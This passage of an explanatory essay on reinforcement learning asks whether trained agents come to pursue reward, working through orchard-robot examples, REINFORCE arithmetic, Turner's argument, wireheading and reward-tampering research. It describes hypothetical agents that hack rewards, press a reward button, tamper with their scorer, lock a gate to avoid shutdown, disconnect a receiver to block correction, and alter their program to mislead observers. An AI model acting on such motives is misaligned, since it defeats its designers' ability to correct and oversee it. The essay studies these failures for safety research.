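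Which description fits better can depend on which hypotheses the observer includes. In another trial, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The agent description fits much better if the hypotheses include agents that can change goals, but otherwise the device description fits better.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a related measure, under which a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function helps predict its behaviour. This excludes a reward of 0 for everything, which is compatible with any action and so predicts none. If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the measure uses the best-fitting one from a chosen class, such as all functions of whether a mouse gets the cheese. The class has to be limited because otherwise the copied reward function would be a candidate for every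 system. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead gives more weight to simple reward functions, such as those that are zero in most states.

Simplicity also can't always determine which reward function an agent has. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who doesn't know how rational an agent is. The observer has to infer both a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases. The observer could describe an apple-picking robot as getting a reward of 1 per apple and always choosing the best plan, or as getting −1 per apple and always choosing the worst plan. These descriptions differ by two minus signs, so they are about equally simple, and they imply the same behaviour in every environment.

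Another possibility is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour, paired with a reward of 0 for everything. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such pairs are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program. A list of movements would be much longer than "it wants apples", but the planner could produce the same movements with the short program "do whatever a good apple-picker would do", without attaching any value to apples. Orseau and colleagues notice a similar problem with their own method and suggest counting computing time as well as program length.

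Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they can't get these from the behaviour itself. But assuming that the robot is reasonably competent is enough to rule out the apple-hater, and people make such assumptions about one another all the time.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a different difficulty, which is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse running towards some cheese might want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and it might not run if it could eat the cheese only later. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. We could answer many of their questions by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal, though a finer description would always be possible. And once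 an observer has chosen which models to compare, the system's behaviour determines which of them predicts better.

Still, even if describing an agent as wanting something predicts its behaviour well, that doesn't show the agent has an explicit objective. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. A full mechanical description would be a huge list of connection strengths, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. They say this kind of description can fit a system very well even if the system only reacts to its inputs. The network might have no representation of winning that is separable from its knowledge of which moves to make.

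### Whose goal does a reward function record?

Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective from objective goals partly by what the preferences are about. Subjective goals are preferences over the agent's own history of observations and actions, while objective goals are preferences over what the designer observes, which may include things the agent never sees. Suppose a robot collects apples in a basket. The designer can look into the basket and prefers unbruised apples, but the robot's camera can't see bruises. Two histories that are identical to the robot can then earn different rewards, so the reward function can't represent the robot's preferences over its own histories.

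Bowling and colleagues' theorem shows that a suitable reward function exists for any preferences that satisfy the axioms, whether they are the agent's or the designer's. But it gives us no reason to think that the agent receiving the rewards has those preferences. In ordinary training, the reward function records the designer's goal, if it records anyone's. For example, the original orchard scorer ranks pressing the button above picking apples, although nobody had that preference.

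Designers can also have good reasons to use rewards that differ from their own goals. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the designer from the agent. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, treat the choice of the agent's internal rewards as a design problem. They argue that well-chosen internal rewards can help a limited agent serve the designer's goals better.

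In the two-tree example, a robot that looks only one step ahead stays at the first tree, because picking earns 1 and walking earns 0. With the shaped rewards, the first step of the walk earns 1.8, so the robot sets off, and it continues because going on earns 0.7 while turning back earns −2. Measured by the designer's original rewards, its return rises from 2.71 to 4.05. The two reward functions have the same meaning in Abel and Ho's sense, but this robot behaves differently under each. Anyone who read the robot's objective directly from the shaped rewards would wrongly conclude that the designer had given it a goal of reaching the halfway point.

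### When means become ends

Shaping is safe because it subtracts a state's potential when the agent leaves. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study reward functions that reward useful intermediate states without this subtraction. They describe this as conflating reward with value, since these states are good only for what they lead to.

Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental state −1 and the terminal state a large number M. An agent that tries to leave the common state usually waits a long time before reaching the instrumental state. From there it can stay or move to the terminal state, which sends it back to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

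Suppose M is 100 and the wait in the common state averages 98 steps. A full cycle then takes 100 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the reward function is correct except that it assigns M/20 = 5 to the instrumental state, as in one of Marklund and colleagues' illustrations. Under this faulty function, a full cycle earns 105, or 1.05 per step, but staying in the instrumental state forever earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the faulty reward will therefore stay there, and its true average reward will be −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, any reward above about 1.01 for the instrumental state has the same effect, even though the terminal state still earns 100.

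Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this three-state environment. They define the degree of conflation as the weight on value in a weighted average of reward and value. If that weight stays above any fixed positive level, however small, maximising the mixture gives a true average reward of −1 once M is large enough and the wait is long enough.

They also show how such a mixture can arise without anyone writing it down. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, assuming that each choice reflects only the rewards within the clips. But people also consider what a clip is leading up to. If they compare single steps this way, and there is enough data, the standard method learns the value function instead of the reward function, up to a constant. In the three-state environment, maximising the result again gives an average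 of −1, now even for modest values of M.

The proofs of this failure cover only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever an agent can't often revisit the states with high reward but can easily stay in or return to states that are valuable only as steps towards them. They point to a 2018 experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. A reward function learned from human feedback gave high rewards for climbing the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The learned rewards help explain why training produced this behaviour, but a habit of climbing to the top rung and stopping there would have earned just as much reward.

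## Does training on reward produce a policy that pursues reward?

We can't tell from the Atari agent's behaviour whether it had a habit or a desire, but we can work out what a reward does to a policy during training. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) describes REINFORCE, a method simple enough to follow by hand. It is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts the policy directly, in whatever direction raises the expected reward, without needing to learn a value function.

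### What one reward changes

Suppose the orchard robot is under the tree and can either pick an apple, for a reward of 1, or wait, for a reward of 0. The policy stores an adjustable number for each action, called a preference (a technical term that implies nothing about desire). If h₁ is the preference for picking and h₂ the preference for waiting, then

π(pick) = exp(h₁) / [exp(h₁) + exp(h₂)]

and π(wait) is the remaining probability. If both preferences are 0, each action has a probability of 0.5.

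The expected reward J is the sum of each action's reward times its probability. To increase J, we need its gradient ∇J, which measures how much J changes when we change each preference slightly:

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

This sum covers every action, but the robot can try only one at a time. Since ∇π(a) is equal to π(a) × ∇ln π(a), we can rewrite it as

∇J = Σ π(a) × r(a) × ∇ln π(a)

This is the average of r × ∇ln π over the actions that the robot actually takes. One attempt therefore gives an estimate of the gradient that is correct on average, and the algorithm can use it straight away:

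h ← h + α × r × ∇ln π(A)

Here A is the action taken and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. For preferences of this kind, the component of ∇ln π(A) for each action is 1 minus that action's probability if it was the one taken, and the negative of its probability otherwise.

If the robot picks an apple and α is 0.1, the preferences become:

- picking: 0 + 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05
- waiting: 0 + 0.1 × 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.05

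If the robot picks, the probability of picking rises from 50% to about 52.5%. If it waits, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. Averaged over the two cases, the preference for picking rises by 0.025, which is the learning rate times the gradient of 0.25. Williams proves that, in general, for networks that receive a reward after each action, the average update equals the learning rate times the gradient of expected reward if all the connections have the same learning rate.

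### Reward as a multiplier

This rule multiplies the update by the reward. A reward of 5 for picking would have moved each preference by 0.25 and raised the probability of picking to about 62%, while a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 47.5%. Many versions first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward so far. With a baseline of 0.5, picking an apple moves each preference by 0.025. Waiting also moves each preference by 0.025, and it becomes less likely because its reward of 0 is below the baseline.

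The policy doesn't need to receive the reward as an input for this training to work. In Williams's networks, each unit's output depends on its inputs and the strengths of its connections. The units receive the reward only after the network has acted, and the learning rule uses it to change those strengths. A designer could also supply the reward as an input, for example by showing it on a dial in the corner of the robot's camera image.

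Williams's rule for one common type of unit also shows which connections change:

change in connection = α × r × (y − p) × x

Suppose this unit closes the gripper. Then p is the probability of closing it, y is 1 if it closes and 0 if not, and x is the strength of the signal arriving through that connection. Imagine that the unit has three inputs, which respond to a red patch ahead, a blue wall behind the tree and the scorer's display. The robot sees a red patch and the blue wall, but not the display. If p is 0.5 and the gripper closes on an apple, the changes are:

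- red patch: 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05
- blue wall: 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05
- scorer's display: 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0 = 0

So the reward strengthens the connections that were active when the robot made its choice, whether or not they had anything to do with the apple. With a baseline, the connection from the wall will weaken again if the robot sometimes closes its gripper in front of the wall and gets nothing. If there is always an apple in front of the wall, training can't separate the two. When a reward comes only at the end of an episode, Williams's rule adds up these terms over every step and multiplies the total by the reward, so the reward strengthens a pointless turn on the way to the tree along with the picking. Training needs many more episodes to separate the steps that mattered from those that didn't.

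### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a training process like this will generally not produce agents that mainly want reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In the orchard, a reward optimizer would press the button to make the scorer read 5 rather than pick apples with the scorer unplugged. By this definition, an agent can be a reward optimizer without representing reward internally.

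Applied to the orchard, the argument goes as follows:

1. Reward affects a policy by updating it, so that the computations that led to the reward become more likely in similar situations.
2. Early in training, those computations are about the robot's surroundings, such as red patches and branches. The robot has no thoughts about reward that the updates could strengthen.
3. Training therefore produces an agent that cares about apples, or about something else that went along with reward, before the agent can understand what reward is.
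4. Once the agent does understand the button, it can foresee that pressing it would train it to press buttons and pick fewer apples. Since it cares about apples, it leaves the button alone.

Turner thinks this is also why most people don't wirehead. They have come to care about things like dogs, and wireheading would make them care less about those things.

The claim that reward updates the policy follows from the mathematics, but the claim that early computations are about apples rather than reward is empirical and depends on what the network could already represent when training began. Refusing to press the button requires much more, because the agent must have a goal, predict how training would change that goal, and act on the prediction. A policy that consists of reflexes may also never press the button, but not because it predicts that pressing it would change its goal.

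Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return, but the proofs assume that the learner explores thoroughly enough to find out about the rewards available. Turner replies to an objection based on these proofs by arguing that if they applied to us, our own learning could force us to become drug addicts. A sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would raise the value of every step on the way there, until we set off to get it. An agent that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so designers don't build agents that explore like this.

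Another objection is that training selects policies for getting reward, so it should produce policies that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people don't make that their overriding aim. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever coincides with it. If a maze-running agent gets reward only at the exit, which is the only red object in the maze, training selects equally strongly for getting reward, reaching exits and reaching red things.

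Despite this conclusion, Turner expects intelligent agents to have some weaker desires about reward, and accepts that some people care about it strongly.

Turner's essay also claims that reward doesn't express how good an outcome is and so isn't an objective at all. This is too strong if it means that a reward function can't define a goal, since a reward function ranks policies whether or not the trained network uses that ranking. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, argued in the comments on the essay that this part of the dispute is about words. Van Merwijk says the paper already treated reward as reinforcing existing computations, even though it called the reward function an "objective".

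Turner originally claimed that the essay's main lessons applied to reinforcement learning in general, but added a note in September 2023 saying that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. These include REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The restriction matters because an agent that plans ahead may use predictions of reward to choose its actions, as the next section discusses.

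### If the robot tries the button

Turner's argument assumes the robot hasn't pressed the button before it starts to care about apples. Suppose the tree and the button are both within reach, and the robot has learned to pick apples 99.9% of the time. It then presses the button by accident and gets a reward of 5. With no baseline and a learning rate of 0.1, the preference for pressing rises by 0.1 × 5 × 0.999, or about 0.5, and the preference for picking falls by the same amount. The probability of pressing rises from 0.1% to about 0.27%.

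Picking apples is now so routine that each further apple hardly changes the preferences. It would take about 3,000 apples to undo the effect of that one press, and the robot will on average press the button again within 400 attempts, so it will eventually come to prefer pressing. But if the button is out of reach throughout training, REINFORCE will never make pressing more likely through the robot's experience of it, however large the reward would have been.

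Turner accepts that if the agent pressed the button early, it would become more likely to press it again, and he recommends keeping the button away from the agent until it can understand what pressing it would do. This is sensible advice, but the result then depends on how carefully the designer sets up the training. The advice also helps only with scorer errors the designer knows about.

Even a robot that presses the button all day may not want reward. The training updates strengthened whatever was active when it pressed, perhaps a response to round things on posts. The designer could test this by stopping the training, then disconnecting the button from the scorer and connecting a lever instead while the robot watches. If the robot has only learned to press buttons, it will keep pressing, but if it wants a high reading and understands the rewiring, it will go to the lever.

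In the original orchard, both robots choose reward without apples over apples without reward, so both look like reward optimisers. Turner's definition separates them only because it includes the word "reliably". Turner has since proposed a stricter standard, to settle predictions about future systems. The system must choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in a wide range of tasks, must try to influence the reward signal itself, and this behaviour must come from ordinary training rather than instructions to maximise reward. A button-pressing habit would fail the first condition. A robot that wanted the signal only so that the designer wouldn't scrap it might meet all three.

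### Would a policy that aims at reward do better?

In a comment on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Over time, training should therefore favour agents that pursue reward. He accepts that this isn't a theorem, but thinks that if one policy gets more reward than another, that is a strong reason to expect training to find it instead.

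This objection also applies without a button. Suppose the scorer counts one apple in ten twice if the robot holds its apples up to the camera. A robot that wants apples earns 1 per apple, but a robot that aims at the score holds them up and earns 1.1 on average. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, gives the more realistic example of an AI trained on human ratings of its answers, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer people will rate highest. If reward and task differ slightly everywhere, the agent can't avoid the difference by staying away from a few dangerous situations.

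Turner replies that a higher score explains why training should reach a certain policy, but not how it would get there. In reinforcement learning, the policy determines what experience it learns from. Turner imagines an agent that has come to care about raspberries and learns that a maze contains a blueberry worth 100 times as much reward. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change what it cares about, it can avoid the maze, so no update will ever push it towards blueberries. This could happen only if the agent controls its own exploration. The robot's policy above never gives any action a probability of exactly zero, and designers often add randomness so that agents try actions they would otherwise avoid.

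Steve Byrnes, another commenter on the essay, takes a position between the two: he would say only that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Reward and the task usually go together in an agent's early experience, so the agent might come to want either one or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. Training can also favour a policy with a slightly lower score for other reasons. For example, designers often use regularisation, which penalises networks with features such as large connection strengths, and the higher-scoring policy may have more of these features.

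The scorer's double-counting doesn't show that training would produce a desire for reward either, because a robot with a simple habit of holding apples up to the camera also earns 1.1 per apple. Christiano's objection is strongest when there are many tasks with different scorers, because a policy made of habits would need a separate one for each quirk, while "do whatever will score highly" covers them all.

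*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a similar reason for taking the hypothesis seriously. Seeking reward is a simple goal, and it doesn't require extra reasoning about means and ends. A robot that wants to fill the orchard with statues might also pick apples in training so that the designer keeps it, but it has to work out each time that picking apples serves this purpose. However, the essay argues that the same two advantages make other goals related to doing well in training plausible too, such as increasing the total in the designer's logbook or being the version that the designer keeps.

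Variety in training can also favour reward-seeking directly. Suppose a network learns ten tasks, and an internal signal meaning "this will score highly" is active in all of them, while one meaning "there is an apple ahead" is active in only one. If the network succeeds once at each task, Williams's rule strengthens the connection from the shared signal ten times and the connection from the apple signal once. *Physics of RL*, which studies this process with toy models, formalises the idea that diverse training environments may favour such general patterns. This effect occurs only if what the network learns in one environment carries over to the others. Thinking explicitly about reward may also help an agent improve faster, by leading it to try strategies it would otherwise miss.

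Turner had already noted in 2022 that training on varied tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might strengthen thoughts about reward on every task. Turner answered that this training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities. That is true of the agents' behaviour in training, but it doesn't address the advantage of one signal shared across tasks over many separate ones.

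Designers also select among training algorithms, keeping those whose policies get the most reward, so they may end up with algorithms that are good at producing reward maximisers. Turner thinks this pressure is probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. It also favours *getting* reward, which the robot with a habit can do as well as the robot with a desire. Designers who see a robot pressing the button are also likely to repair the scorer, so their choices favour policies that get high scores without visibly cheating.

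*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why arguments from selection can't settle this question. It compares three predictions about powerful AI systems: that they will pursue reward for its own sake, that they will have a collection of context-dependent patterns, and that they will have almost arbitrary long-term goals. All three are justified on the same grounds, that an AI with the predicted motivation would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that motivations that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes later. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an agent's own reflection might change its motivations. This is a large omission here, because Turner's explanation of why a clever agent would leave the button alone depends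 on such reflection.

### When the policy already understands reward

The weakest part of Turner's 2022 argument is its assumption that a network has no thoughts about reward at the start of training. Turner anticipated the objection that such thoughts could arise and be strengthened, and replied by asking why an agent tidying up in a blue room wouldn't come to think about making the walls blue. This reply is fair for a network that starts with random connections, because nothing in it represents the scorer, so the update has no active signal of that kind to strengthen.

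A large language model, by contrast, has already learned from vast amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, including descriptions of rewards, tests and graders. In Williams's rule, x is then no longer 0 for the connection from "this will score highly". If that signal is active when the model chooses a successful answer, the update can strengthen that connection, just as it strengthened the one from the red patch.

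Turner conceded this point in 2025 and now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022. A model may know about reward in advance, and may also have picked up from its reading the stereotype that clever AIs always try to get reward, which it may then imitate. Turner also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. But Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself turn a system into a reward optimiser. This is now an empirical question, and a later section covers the experiments.

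### Reward hacking

Many people have taken reward hacking as evidence against Turner's view. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high reward in a way that its designers didn't intend. For example, a language model rewarded for writing a program that passes a set of tests may write one that can only return the expected answers to those tests.

Turner replies that the term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, the agent finds an unintended way of doing what the scorer rewards. Examples are the program that contains its own test answers and an orchard robot that drops an apple and picks it up again to have it counted twice. In reward optimisation, the agent tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the scoring program so that it always returns the highest possible value. According to Turner, almost all observed reward hacking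 is specification gaming, whereas the 2022 argument was about reward optimisation.

The calculation with the button supports this reply. REINFORCE strengthens any action that happens to bring a high reward, so we should expect unintended solutions even from a policy that has no representation of reward. For example, a policy can develop a habit of dropping apples and picking them up again in the same way that it develops a habit of picking them.

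But the reply shows only that reward hacking is weak evidence of a desire for reward, not that the agent lacks one. A robot that wanted a high score would also pick the same apple twice. The two explanations predict different behaviour if we give the robot a new scorer with a different fault. A robot acting from habit will go on dropping apples, while one that aims at the score may examine the new scorer and find its fault. If an agent exploits many unfamiliar scorers, each in a different way, its behaviour is much harder to explain by habit.

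A policy's own account of its behavior may not show whether it pursues reward. Turner points out that a language model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AIs. It might also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

### A represented goal or a pointer to the signal

Turner's essay draws on an earlier distinction, known by the slogan "utility ≠ reward". As Turner summarises it, reward optimises the trained agent, but the agent doesn't necessarily optimise for reward. Engineers have optimised the shape of a bottle cap to keep bottles closed, for example, but the cap isn't trying to achieve anything. A trained policy could likewise have no goal, or it could have a goal of its own, which is what "utility" means in the slogan.

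During training, the exit was always the only red object in the maze-running agent's mazes. Suppose the designer then stops training the agent and puts it in mazes with blue exits and scattered red objects. Its goal seems to be reaching exits if it heads for the exits, or reaching red things if it heads for the red objects. The reward during training was the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the policy.

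An agent may have its own representation of what to achieve, such as apples in the basket, or its goal may be more like a pointer to an outside signal, such as "whatever the scorer rewards". The agent is pursuing reward only in the second case, where it has to find out what the scorer rewards.

A policy could aim at a reward that it never receives if it has learned enough about how the scorer works. Some people argue that reward can't be a policy's objective because the policy doesn't receive the reward when it chooses, and nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. But people work for a reputation after their death, which they will never observe, because they have beliefs about what will bring it about. Giving the policy the reward as an input would probably make it more likely to develop such an aim, but isn't necessary.

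If the designer changes the scorer to reward pears instead of apples and tells the robot about the change without retraining it, a robot that represents apples as its goal will keep picking apples, while a robot with a pointer to the scorer will switch to pears immediately. If training resumes, the first robot may change too, but only gradually, and only if it sometimes picks a pear, so that the updates can reinforce that behaviour. The designer can redirect the second robot without retraining it. But if that robot learns that the scorer also rewards pressing the button, it has the same reason to press it as it had to switch to pears.

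## Must an agent that plans ahead plan for reward?

REINFORCE can train a policy that predicts nothing, and such a policy can get reward without aiming at it. A planner predicts the outcome of each course of action and needs a way to score those outcomes before it can choose. If the score is the predicted reward signal, the planner literally pursues reward, but a designer can have the same planner use a different score.

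Suppose the orchard robot has battery for ten steps, knows exactly what the button does and doesn't discount later steps. It can pick an apple at every step, for a reading of 1 each time. Or it can spend two steps walking to the button and press it on the remaining eight, for a reading of 5 each time. Picking brings 10 apples and readings that add up to 10. Pressing brings no apples and readings that add up to 40. The choice depends on how the robot scores these two futures:

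- A robot that adds up the readings it expects compares 40 with 10 and walks to the button.
- A robot that adds up the apples it expects compares 0 with 10 and stays at the tree.
- A robot that treats readings as evidence of what is worth having needs a probability before it can choose. Suppose it gives a probability of p to the idea that readings are worth having in themselves, and otherwise believes that only apples are. Pressing is then worth 40p, while picking is worth 10 whichever idea is right, so the robot stays at the tree if p is below 0.25.

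All three robots have the same map of the orchard and search it equally well.

### Planning for the signal

The best-known planner that aims at future reward exists only on paper. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, write down a general planner that includes AIXI as a special case:

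V(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × V(hao)

V(h) = w × u(h) + max V(ha)

Here h is the history of actions and observations so far, a is a possible next action, and o is an observation that might follow it. The first line averages over what might happen after the action, using the agent's probabilities ρ. The second line multiplies the utility u of the history by a weight w, which depends on how far ahead that history lies, and adds the value of the best next action. The agent alternates between the two lines up to its planning horizon and then takes the action with the highest V(ha).

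In AIXI, the utility u(h) is the reward contained in the latest observation, and the probabilities come from

ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|)

The sum covers every computer program q that would have produced the observations in h in response to the actions in h, and |q| is the program's length in bits. AIXI therefore considers every computable environment that fits its experience, and each extra bit in a program halves its weight. No computer could do this calculation in full, but theorists can use AIXI to ask what planning for reward leads to when the agent's ability is not the limit.

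Ring and Orseau give such an agent a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that alters observations in any way the agent chooses. A reward-planning agent can program the box to replace every reward with the maximum. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, so that an apple now earns 0.2 and the button would earn 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn full marks in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

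P > 1/(2 − r)

With r at 0.2, that means a probability of about 56%. The agent can reach this level of confidence by exploring.

This is the purest form of wireheading, which is named after an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Rats in the experiment could press a bar to send current through a wire into the brain's reward centre, and they neglected food to do so. Hibbard (2013) points out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the comparison with the rats is exact only for agents that have a reward signal. But Ring and Orseau argue that other agents would use the box too. An agent whose goal is to make certain observations can have the box supply them, and an agent that wants to predict its observations correctly can have the box repeat something predictable. Both have to replace their real observations to do this, whereas the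 reward-planner changes only the reward and still sees everything else. Of the four agents they consider, only the one that seeks new knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it can't learn anything new about the world from it. So the problem comes from scoring what reaches an agent's sensors, and reward is only one example.

Ring and Orseau also consider what happens if the environment can alter the agent's program. Once an agent has set its reward to the maximum, it can lose reward mainly by losing its program or its access to the box. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-planning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

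The orchard example shows this on a smaller scale. Suppose the designer will switch the robot off after six steps unless it spends one step locking the gate. The robot that adds up readings gets 20 if it leaves the gate open and 35 if it locks the gate. But the robot that adds up apples would also lock the gate, because it would then get 9 apples instead of 6. Replacing reward with another goal doesn't remove the motive for self-preservation.

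### Can the robot find out what its reward depends on?

The calculation of 40 against 10 assumed that the robot already knew about the button. A robot that has only picked apples might think that reward depends on apples and never try anything else. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would not stay in this position. If people send an agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, the agent can suppose that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because whatever the agent does, the reward it receives is the reward that was sent.

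Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about its future rewards. On the apple hypothesis, it gets 1 for each apple and nothing for the button. On the signal hypothesis, it gets whatever the scorer reads, including 5 for the button. Both fit everything it has seen. It could walk to the button and press it once. If the reward is 5, it can keep pressing, for a total of 40. If the reward is 0, it can walk back and use the last five steps to pick apples, for a total of 5. With a probability of p for the signal hypothesis, the test is worth

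40p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 35p

This is more than the 10 from staying at the tree if p is above one in seven, or about 14%. The same test gives up a smaller share of the reward in a longer plan, so p needs to be only about 7% with 20 steps and about 0.13% with 1,000. If the signal hypothesis takes a program three bits longer than the apple hypothesis, AIXI's weighting gives it one chance in nine, or about 11%, so the robot would stay at the tree with ten steps of battery and test the button with twenty.

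The calculation also shows that the argument works only if the agent thinks of the signal hypothesis, gives it more than a negligible probability, plans far enough ahead and expects to lose little by testing it. Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. This is hard to dispute, since people easily think of the signal hypothesis. A designer might give the robot a strong initial bias towards the apple hypothesis, but the further ahead the robot plans, the stronger that bias has to be.

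The designer might instead guard the button. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the argument, lists two relevant assumptions: an advanced agent has many complex actions available, for instance through the internet, and it can probably beat a less capable opponent in any winnable game. These are plausible for an agent far more capable than the people guarding the button, but they don't hold for a robot with a gripper facing a locked box.

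A more basic objection is that the argument covers only agents that treat reward as information about what to pursue. The robot that adds up apples can consider both hypotheses, conclude that the button probably gives a reward of 5, and still have no reason to press it, because it isn't uncertain about its goal. The reasoning about messages doesn't settle whether training would produce such a robot, which is the question the policy-gradient argument was meant to answer. But the reasoning can still apply to a robot that doesn't want reward for its own sake. If a robot wants high readings only so that the designer won't scrap it, it has the same motive to find out what produces them.

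Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and their concerns about each. One way is myopia, or planning only a short way ahead. In the orchard, a robot that plans two steps ahead will never walk to the button, because it can't foresee pressing it, but it will also never walk two steps to a better tree.

### Scoring outcomes with the present function

A planner can avoid some of these problems by using the reward function it has now to score the future. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber on programs that can rewrite themselves. Let Θₜ be the scoring program in force at step t, and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) the reward it gives to the state Sₜ. A standard reward-planner maximises

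R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

so it can gain by changing later versions of Θ. The alternative is to score every future state with the present version:

R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

Suppose the scoring program gives 1 per apple, and pressing the button rewrites it to give 5 at every step. The standard planner expects a total reward of 40 from pressing the button. A planner that scores futures with the current program expects 0, because that future contains no apples.

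Everitt and colleagues call this kind of interference reward function tampering. They analyse it with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to what it affects. Changing the scorer can be a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through the scorer, to the reward the agent is maximising. Scoring with the present program removes the direct path, because nothing the agent does now can alter the program it already has. The diagrams can rule out a motive for tampering but can't prove that one exists, because a path shows only that an influence is possible.

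The program can still affect the robot's plans indirectly, because a later change to it will affect what the robot does afterwards. Suppose the designer plans to replace "1 per apple" with "1 per pear" after five steps, and the robot could prevent this by spending its first step disconnecting its receiver. If it foresees that it will switch to pears, it expects 5 apples from accepting the change and 9 from preventing it, so it disconnects the receiver. The designer could instead build the robot to plan as if it would keep picking apples whatever happens to the program. It would then expect 10 apples from leaving the receiver connected and 9 from disconnecting it, so it would leave the receiver connected. It would accept the correction because it wrongly expects 10 apples.

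Everitt and colleagues illustrate the choice with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's program starts out rewarding rocks. Walking past the user corrects the program, and stepping on certain tiles changes its settings. The best behaviour depends on how the agent plans:

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
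|---|---|
| The rewards it will actually receive | Sets the program to reward both objects, then collects both |
| Reward by its present program, allowing for later changes to its behaviour | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Reward by its present program, ignoring later changes to its behaviour | Neither avoids the user nor alters the settings, and gathers diamonds |
| The reward the user intends, with the user's correction as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

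An agent that ignores later changes also has no reason to protect its program from accidents. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more. They also state the conditions under which the motives disappear, one of which is that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the program, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

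These designs prevent tampering, but they don't correct a reward function that was wrong from the start. In the original orchard, the rule already gave 5 for pressing the button, so a robot that uses that rule to evaluate the future still scores pressing at 40 and picking at 10, without altering anything.

### Apples in the world or apples on camera

Now suppose that the scoring program is correct and safe from interference, but the button lowers a picture of five apples in front of the scorer's camera. The program counts the apples in the camera image, so it gives the predicted image a score of 5 at every step. The robot therefore presses the button, even though it evaluates plans with its present program. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, tampering with the reward function's input.

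Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility from that model. The robot would count the apples it believes are in the basket. Since its model includes the picture, lowering the picture wouldn't raise the count.

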